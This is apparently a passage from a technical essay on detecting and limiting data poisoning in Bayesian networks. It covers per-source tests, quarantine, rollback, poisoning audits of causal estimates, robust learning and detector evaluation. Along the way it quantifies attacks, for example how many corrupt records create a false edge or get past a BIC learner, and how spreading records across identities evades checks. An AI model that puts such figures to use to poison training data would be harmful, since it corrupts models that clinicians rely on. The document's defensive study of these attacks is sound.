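After an alarm, the defender still has to find out why the batch differs from what the reference model predicts. The batch may be poisoned, the population may have changed, or the reference model may have been poor and the new data may be correcting it. In 2019, Alsuwat and colleagues described distinguishing a real shift from what they call model enrichment as ongoing work. In model enrichment, the first model was learned from data that did not fully represent the population.

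Rejecting every flagged batch would be simple, but it could discard data needed to keep the network accurate. In *Sequential Update of Bayesian Network Structure*, Friedman and Goldszmidt (1997) argue that people maintaining a network cannot ignore new data, because models contain errors and the world changes.

The Chest Clinic figures below are original calculations from the network's probability tables. They assume 20,000 trusted records, batches of 2,000, and counts equal to their expected values unless stated otherwise.

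### Telling poisoning from change

A sign of a poor reference model is that the structure check flags a batch while the distribution test finds no difference between the batch's counts and the trusted ones. Suppose the defender started with only 4,000 trusted records. The χ² statistic for travel (A) and tuberculosis (T), given E, would be 3.3, below the threshold of 3.84, so the PC algorithm would leave out the true edge A – T. Adding a clean batch of 2,000 records would raise the statistic to 5.0, so the algorithm would include the edge and the structure check would flag the batch.

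If the learned structure changes but the distribution does not, this suggests that the reference model was missing something. The main exception is slow poisoning, where a clean batch can complete an attack that began in earlier batches. Before accepting a new edge, the defender should check whether the evidence for it is spread evenly over the trusted data or comes mostly from a few recent batches.

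If the trusted data left out part of the population, a correct batch will fail the distribution test too. To tell the difference, the defender needs to know who supplied each record. Suppose ten clinics each contribute 100 smokers to a batch, and 50 of the 1,000 have lung cancer instead of the expected 100. If every clinic reports five cases, a χ² test for differences between clinics gives zero. If five clinics report ten cases each and the others report none, χ² is 52.6, far above the threshold of 16.9 for nine degrees of freedom. The uneven pattern is more suspicious because a real fall in the cancer rate should affect most clinics.

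Knowing the source also makes small attacks much easier to detect. The exact test on a whole batch gave a probability of about 1 in 11,000 for the seven false travellers with lung cancer who create the edge A – E. If all seven come from one clinic that supplied 200 records, the probability is about 1 in 6 billion, which is still very strong evidence after correcting for testing ten clinics.

Such a result shows that the clinic is unusual, but not that it is dishonest. A cancer hospital that treats many patients from abroad would produce the same result. A pattern spread across several sources is also ambiguous, since an attacker who controls seven accounts can send one record from each. Agreement between sources is good evidence only if the defender has verified that they are independent.

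New data from a source the attacker cannot influence are the best evidence, and a targeted sample can be small. With the seven corrupt records included, about 8 of the batch's 26 travellers without tuberculosis (31%) have lung cancer, compared with 5.5% in the trusted data. The defender could ask another hospital for the records of 20 travellers without tuberculosis and treat four or more cases of lung cancer as support for the batch. The chance of finding that many is 2% if the old rate still holds and 91% if the batch's rate is correct. Selecting patients by travel history does not bias the comparison, but only 1% of patients are travellers, so the hospital must be able to search its files for them. Confirming a smaller change would take more patients.

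Alsuwat and colleagues also suggest having competing learning algorithms vote, which could expose an attack tuned to one learner. A learner that uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common score for choosing networks, accepts an extra parameter only if it improves the fit, measured by G², by more than the natural logarithm of the number of records. For 20,000 records, that limit is 9.9, and an attacker would need 13 extra travellers with lung cancer to pass it instead of seven. However, an attacker who knows about the vote can add 13. All the algorithms learn from the same data, so their agreement cannot show that the data are genuine.

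### Networks that adapt to new conditions

A separate line of research tries to keep a network up to date as conditions change. Nielsen and Nielsen (2008), in *Adapting Bayes Network Structures to Non-stationary Domains*, studied data streams that change abruptly, such as measurements from a factory that replaces a machine part. Their method works as follows:

1. For each new record, score how badly the value of each variable fits the values of all the others.
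2. For each variable, compare its latest k scores with the k scores before them. A sustained rise suggests a change.
3. When the rise has reached its peak, relearn the connections of the affected variables from the latest k records.
4. Merge the relearned parts with the rest of the old network.

They tested this on random networks of 10 or 20 variables, with k set to 100 or 300. Each stream drew at most 1,000 records from each of 15 networks in turn. The method usually stayed closer to the true distribution than earlier methods that relearn at fixed intervals, including Friedman and Goldszmidt's. But Friedman and Goldszmidt's method often did better on streams where the variables depended strongly on each other. Results for the structure of the learned networks were hard to interpret. Many updates made the network worse, partly because they estimated new probability tables from only a few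 hundred records.

Nielsen and Nielsen's method helps a defender by showing which variables have changed, and so where to look. Using it to update a network automatically would be dangerous, because an attacker who supplied 300 consecutive records could get part of the network relearned from those records alone. The method also excludes gradual change, which is how a patient attacker would work, and its proof of correctness requires at least 2k records between changes.

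### Quarantine

While the cause of an alarm is unknown, the defender can keep the batch in quarantine, neither merging nor deleting it:

1. Store the whole batch unchanged, with the source and arrival time of every record. Holding back only the flagged records would bias the trusted data.
2. Continue to use the network learned before the batch arrived.
3. Repeat the failed test for each source separately.
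4. Compare the batch with later batches from other verified sources, or request an independent sample.
5. Release or reject the data by a date set in advance, and record the reason.

The deadline keeps quarantined data from being left out permanently without review. Learning a second network that includes the quarantined data also helps. If both networks lead to the same medical decisions, the review can wait. If they lead to different decisions for a patient, the doctor can be told that the recommendation depends on quarantined data.

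An attacker can also use quarantine to keep genuine data out. Adding a few suspicious records to a shared batch could block all 2,000 records. Step 3 limits the damage because the defender can release sources that show no sign of the problem. Releasing only those sources still favours data that agree with the existing model, so sources that remain in quarantine need a proper review.

Nielsen and Nielsen use "quarantine" differently, for a waiting period that is also useful after a release. Once their program gives a variable new parents, it does not relearn that variable for the next 2k records, because the old scores came from the old network and comparing them with new ones would be misleading. A defender who replaces the reference model should likewise restart any running statistics that depend on it, but keep the older frozen baseline.

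### Rolling back accepted batches

If a review finds that earlier batches were poisoned, the defender has to remove them from the trusted data. For a small network such as Chest Clinic, a table of 256 counts describes a batch completely, so the defender can simply subtract that table from the total counts and relearn the network. For a large network the full table would be too big, so the defender would keep the records themselves, labelled by batch and source.

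Removing the corrupt batch doesn't undo all its effects, because the defender judged every later batch against trusted data that included it, and may have accepted other corrupt batches or rejected honest ones as a result. The safe procedure is to return to the last clean version and judge all later batches again in order, including the rejected ones. The defender should also log which version of the network was in use each day, so that doctors can review the diagnoses the corrupt batch affected.

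Removing one source at a time can locate an attack better than removing one batch at a time. Suppose ten clinics each supply 200 records to each of four batches, which join 12,000 older records, and one clinic adds the seven corrupt records a few at a time:

| Data left out | χ² for A and E given T |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2 |
| The corrupt clinic | 0 |
| Any honest clinic | 4.4 |

Leaving out the single worst batch, which held three of the seven records, lowered the statistic only to 1.5. The advantage disappears if the attacker uses a different identity each time.

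### Auditing the harm an attacker could do

Some poisoning will pass every check, so the defender also needs to know how much harm it could do. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (Kim, 2026) provides a way to calculate how far an attacker could move the estimate of a treatment's average effect by adding plausible records. The audit does not look for poisoning.

The estimates come from observational data, in which treated and untreated patients may differ. The method Kim audits, augmented inverse-probability weighting, corrects for this with two kinds of fitted model. One gives e(x), the probability that a patient with characteristics x receives the treatment. The others predict the patient's outcome with treatment, μ₁(x), and without it, μ₀(x). Each patient then gets a score, where A is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, and Y is the outcome:

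φ = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) + (A / e(x)) · (Y − μ₁(x)) − ((1 − A) / (1 − e(x))) · (Y − μ₀(x))

The estimated effect ψ is the average score. The weakness comes from dividing by e(x). If only 2% of similar patients receive the treatment, a treated patient's prediction error is multiplied by 50. An outcome two units below the prediction then lowers the score by 100, and adding that one record to a sample of 1,000 lowers the estimate by about 0.1.

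The analyst begins by listing records that would pass routine checks, then sets caps on how many of them each contributor and each site could add. Both must be fixed before the analyst sees which records do the most damage. If the fitted models stay as they are, adding k records to a sample of n moves the estimate by

(sum of the k gains) / (n + k)

where a record's gain is φ − ψ for an upward attack and ψ − φ for a downward one. The audit sorts the records by gain and goes down the list, accepting each record that does not break a cap. Kim proves that the first k accepted records give the largest possible movement for exactly k additions. One pass through the list therefore produces the whole curve of harm against number of records.

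The proof requires the caps to be nested, as they are when each contributor belongs to a single site. If contributors work at several sites, a record accepted early could use up two caps at once and block a better combination, so the analyst would need a more general search.

Kim's running example has two sites and a true treatment effect of 0.5. It allows at most one added record per patient profile, two per contributor, three per site and five overall. When the analyst holds the fitted models fixed, two added records make the estimate negative. It takes four if the analyst refits all the models after each addition. A fast approximation that accounts for refitting still gives a sign change after two records, so it does not replace a full reanalysis.

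### How much source caps help

Kim tested caps on simulated networks of eight sites with 20 contributors each, for a total of 1,600 records. The attacker could add up to 5%, or 80 records, unless a cap prevented it:

| Result at the 5% budget | One record per profile | Added limits of one per contributor, four per site and 32 overall |
|---|---|---|
| Movement with fitted models fixed | 4.47 | 1.79 |
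| Movement after refitting | 0.605 | 0.552 |
| Largest share of the added records from one site | 36.9% | 12.5% |

The caps reduced the movement by 60% when the models stayed fixed but by only 8.8% after refitting, the relevant figure for an analyst who refits. Part of the 60% reduction came from allowing 32 records instead of 80. The caps also prevented any one site or contributor from dominating the attack, which would make it harder to organise.

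Kim also audited a study of 1,566 people that estimated they gained 3.40 kg after giving up smoking. Adding 16 chosen records could lower the estimate by 1.34 kg or raise it by 1.48 kg, and a 5% attack could reduce it to about 0.04 kg. In the simulations, adding plausible records at random had almost no effect, so an ordinary check of the estimate's stability under random variation would have missed this weakness.

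A second theorem gives an upper limit on the movement after refitting, but in the experiments this limit was typically at least 10,000 times the actual movement, so it is too loose to reassure anyone about a particular result.

### What an audit of edges would require

A similar audit for a Bayesian network would report the fewest plausible records needed to add or remove each edge. The greedy method does not apply directly, because a record's gain depends on the records already added. In the attack on A – E, the first corrupt record raises χ² by about 0.09 and the seventh by about 1.1. A false edge must also pass several tests at once, and the same record can help much more with one test than with another, as with the travellers' normal and abnormal X-rays. Each added record can also change which variables are neighbours, and so which tests the PC algorithm runs.

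For eight variables, a search could replace the greedy method if it considered only records that fill the critical cell. For A – E, these records describe travellers with lung cancer but not tuberculosis, and only smoking, bronchitis, dyspnoea and the X-ray result can vary. That leaves 16 kinds of record and 170,544 ways to choose seven of them with repetition. Allowing all 128 possible records would give about 131 billion combinations, too many to relearn the network for each. The restricted search would give an upper limit on the number of records the attack needs, since an attack using other records might need fewer.

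Capping the number of records would do little here, because any clinic that contributes useful data will send more than seven. The defender could instead limit each source's influence by accepting an edge only if it remains when any one source is removed. To create A – E, an attacker would then need 14 records from two sources, 11 from three (split 4, 4 and 3) or eight from eight, so this rule also depends on verified identities. It would remove some true edges, particularly those whose evidence comes mainly from one specialist clinic. Nobody appears to have tested the rule on poisoned networks.

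### Robust learning when the graph is known

Robust learning is the alternative to detecting corrupt records. In *Robust Learning of Fixed-Structure Bayesian Networks*, Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2016) assume an attacker who inspects the learner's N genuine records and the true distribution, then replaces a share ε of the records with arbitrary ones. The attacker can therefore both delete genuine records and add false ones. The learner knows ε and the graph, and has to estimate only the probability tables.

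Their algorithm turns each record into a list with one entry for each row of the tables. If the record's parent values match the row, the entry is the observed value, 0 or 1. Otherwise, it is the current estimate for that row. In clean data, these entries are uncorrelated once the estimates are accurate. If enough corrupt records pull the estimates in one direction, they create correlations. The algorithm finds the direction in which the correlations are strongest, removes records that are too far out in that direction, and repeats until no strong correlation remains.

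The guarantee limits the total variation distance between the true distribution P and the learned distribution Q. Up to a constant factor,

distance(P, Q) ≤ ε · √ln(1/ε) / (α · c)

Here α is the probability of the rarest combination of parent values, and c is a margin that keeps every table entry between c and 1 − c. The bound does not grow with the number of variables if α and c stay the same. The number of records required grows with the number of table rows divided by ε².

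Cheng and colleagues tested the algorithm on ALARM, a 37-variable network for monitoring hospital patients. They drew a million records and corrupted between 5% and 40% of them. The algorithm learned a distribution closer to the truth than ordinary counting did, even though ALARM does not satisfy the requirement for c. However, the corrupt records came from a separate, randomly generated network and were not chosen to defeat the algorithm, so the experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem of how the algorithm performs against a determined attacker.

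The theorem offers no protection for the Chest Clinic network, because the table for E contains only zeros and ones, which makes c zero. Even if a little noise in E raised c to 0.01, the rarest parent combination, tuberculosis with lung cancer, has a probability of only 0.00057, so the bound for seven corrupt records in 20,000 would be about 170. The distance can never exceed 1. The theorem also requires far more data than the 20,000 records available, since 18 rows divided by ε² is about 150 million records.

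More fundamentally, a learned network can contain a false edge even when its distribution is close to the true one. The seven records change the distribution by at most 0.00035. Even in an ideal network where α · c could equal 1, the guarantee would permit an error of about 0.001, so a robust learner could meet it without removing any corrupt records. Cheng and colleagues call learning with an unknown graph a challenging open problem. *Robust Learning of Fixed-Structure Bayesian Networks in Nearly-Linear Time* (2021) pursues a faster algorithm but still assumes the graph is known.

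Keeping the graph fixed limits harm, with or without a robust algorithm. If the defender updates the tables after every batch but changes edges only after a long review, the seven records cannot add the edge A – E. If these records describe smokers with normal X-rays, they raise the estimated rate of lung cancer among smokers from 10% to 10.06% and lower the estimated rate of abnormal X-rays among patients with E = yes from 98% to 97.5%. An attacker who used the full 5% allowance to add 1,000 smokers without cancer would reduce the estimated cancer rate among smokers to 9.1%. However, adding an edge for a real new dependence also has to wait for the review.

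### A protocol for testing a detector

A detector that finds a few planted attacks may still be useless if it also flags most clean batches, or if it needs far more corrupt records than an attacker does. A fair test would measure several things:

1. Count false alarms on clean batches. If 59 independent clean batches produce no alarm, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299. Batches from honest clinics with a different mix of patients should form a separate group.
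2. Measure the detection rate for different numbers of corrupt records, such as 1, 3, 7, 15 and 60. With 300 new random samples for each number, the margin of error is at most about six percentage points.
3. For attacks spread over several batches, report how many batches and how many accepted corrupt records precede the alarm. Attacks that the detector never finds must stay in the results.
4. Measure the damage done before detection.
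5. Repeat the tests on several networks, including large ones and ones without deterministic variables, and with more than one learning algorithm.
6. Let the attacker know the detector and design the attack against it.

For the fourth item, a suitable measure is Nielsen and Nielsen's deviance, which is the distance between the current network and the true one, averaged over the whole stream. If the distance counts incorrect edges, and one false edge is present for three batches out of ten, the deviance is 0.3. Because the true network may change during the stream, deviance also rises when a detector keeps out genuine new data. Distances between distributions are less suitable because seven records barely affect them.

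The last item requires a new attack for every version of the defence. Kim re-ranked the harmful records for each limit on patient weights that he tested. In the experiment on source caps, he also tried the attacks designed for each set of caps against every other set that permitted them. Without this step, a set of caps could have seemed safer only because it was tested against a weaker attack.

Measured against this protocol, the two main studies of poisoned Bayesian networks leave most of the questions open:

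| Test | Alsuwat and colleagues, 2019 | Alzahrani and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on clean batches | No rate reported | Called low, but no rate reported |
| Corrupt records used | 3 to 67, depending on the attack | Not stated |
| Detection rate by number of corrupt records | Not reported | Not reported |
| Delay | Four-batch attacks, but no average delay | Slow attacks left to future work |
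| Damage before detection | Not measured | Not measured |
| Networks | Chest Clinic | Chest Clinic |
| Learning algorithm | PC | PC-stable |
| Repetition | More than 200 experiments on slow attacks, without error rates | One stream of 15 batches for each of four attacks |
| Attacker's knowledge | The learner and the trusted data | No attack designed to evade the detector |
| Real change in the population | Left to future work | Not tested |

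The 2019 study gives more of the information a defender needs, because it reports how many corrupt records each attack required. Alzahrani and colleagues claim that their detector is more accurate than existing ones, but they did not run any other detector on the same data. Their 15 batches per attack are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even if all 15 had been clean and none had raised an alarm, the true rate could have been as high as 18%.
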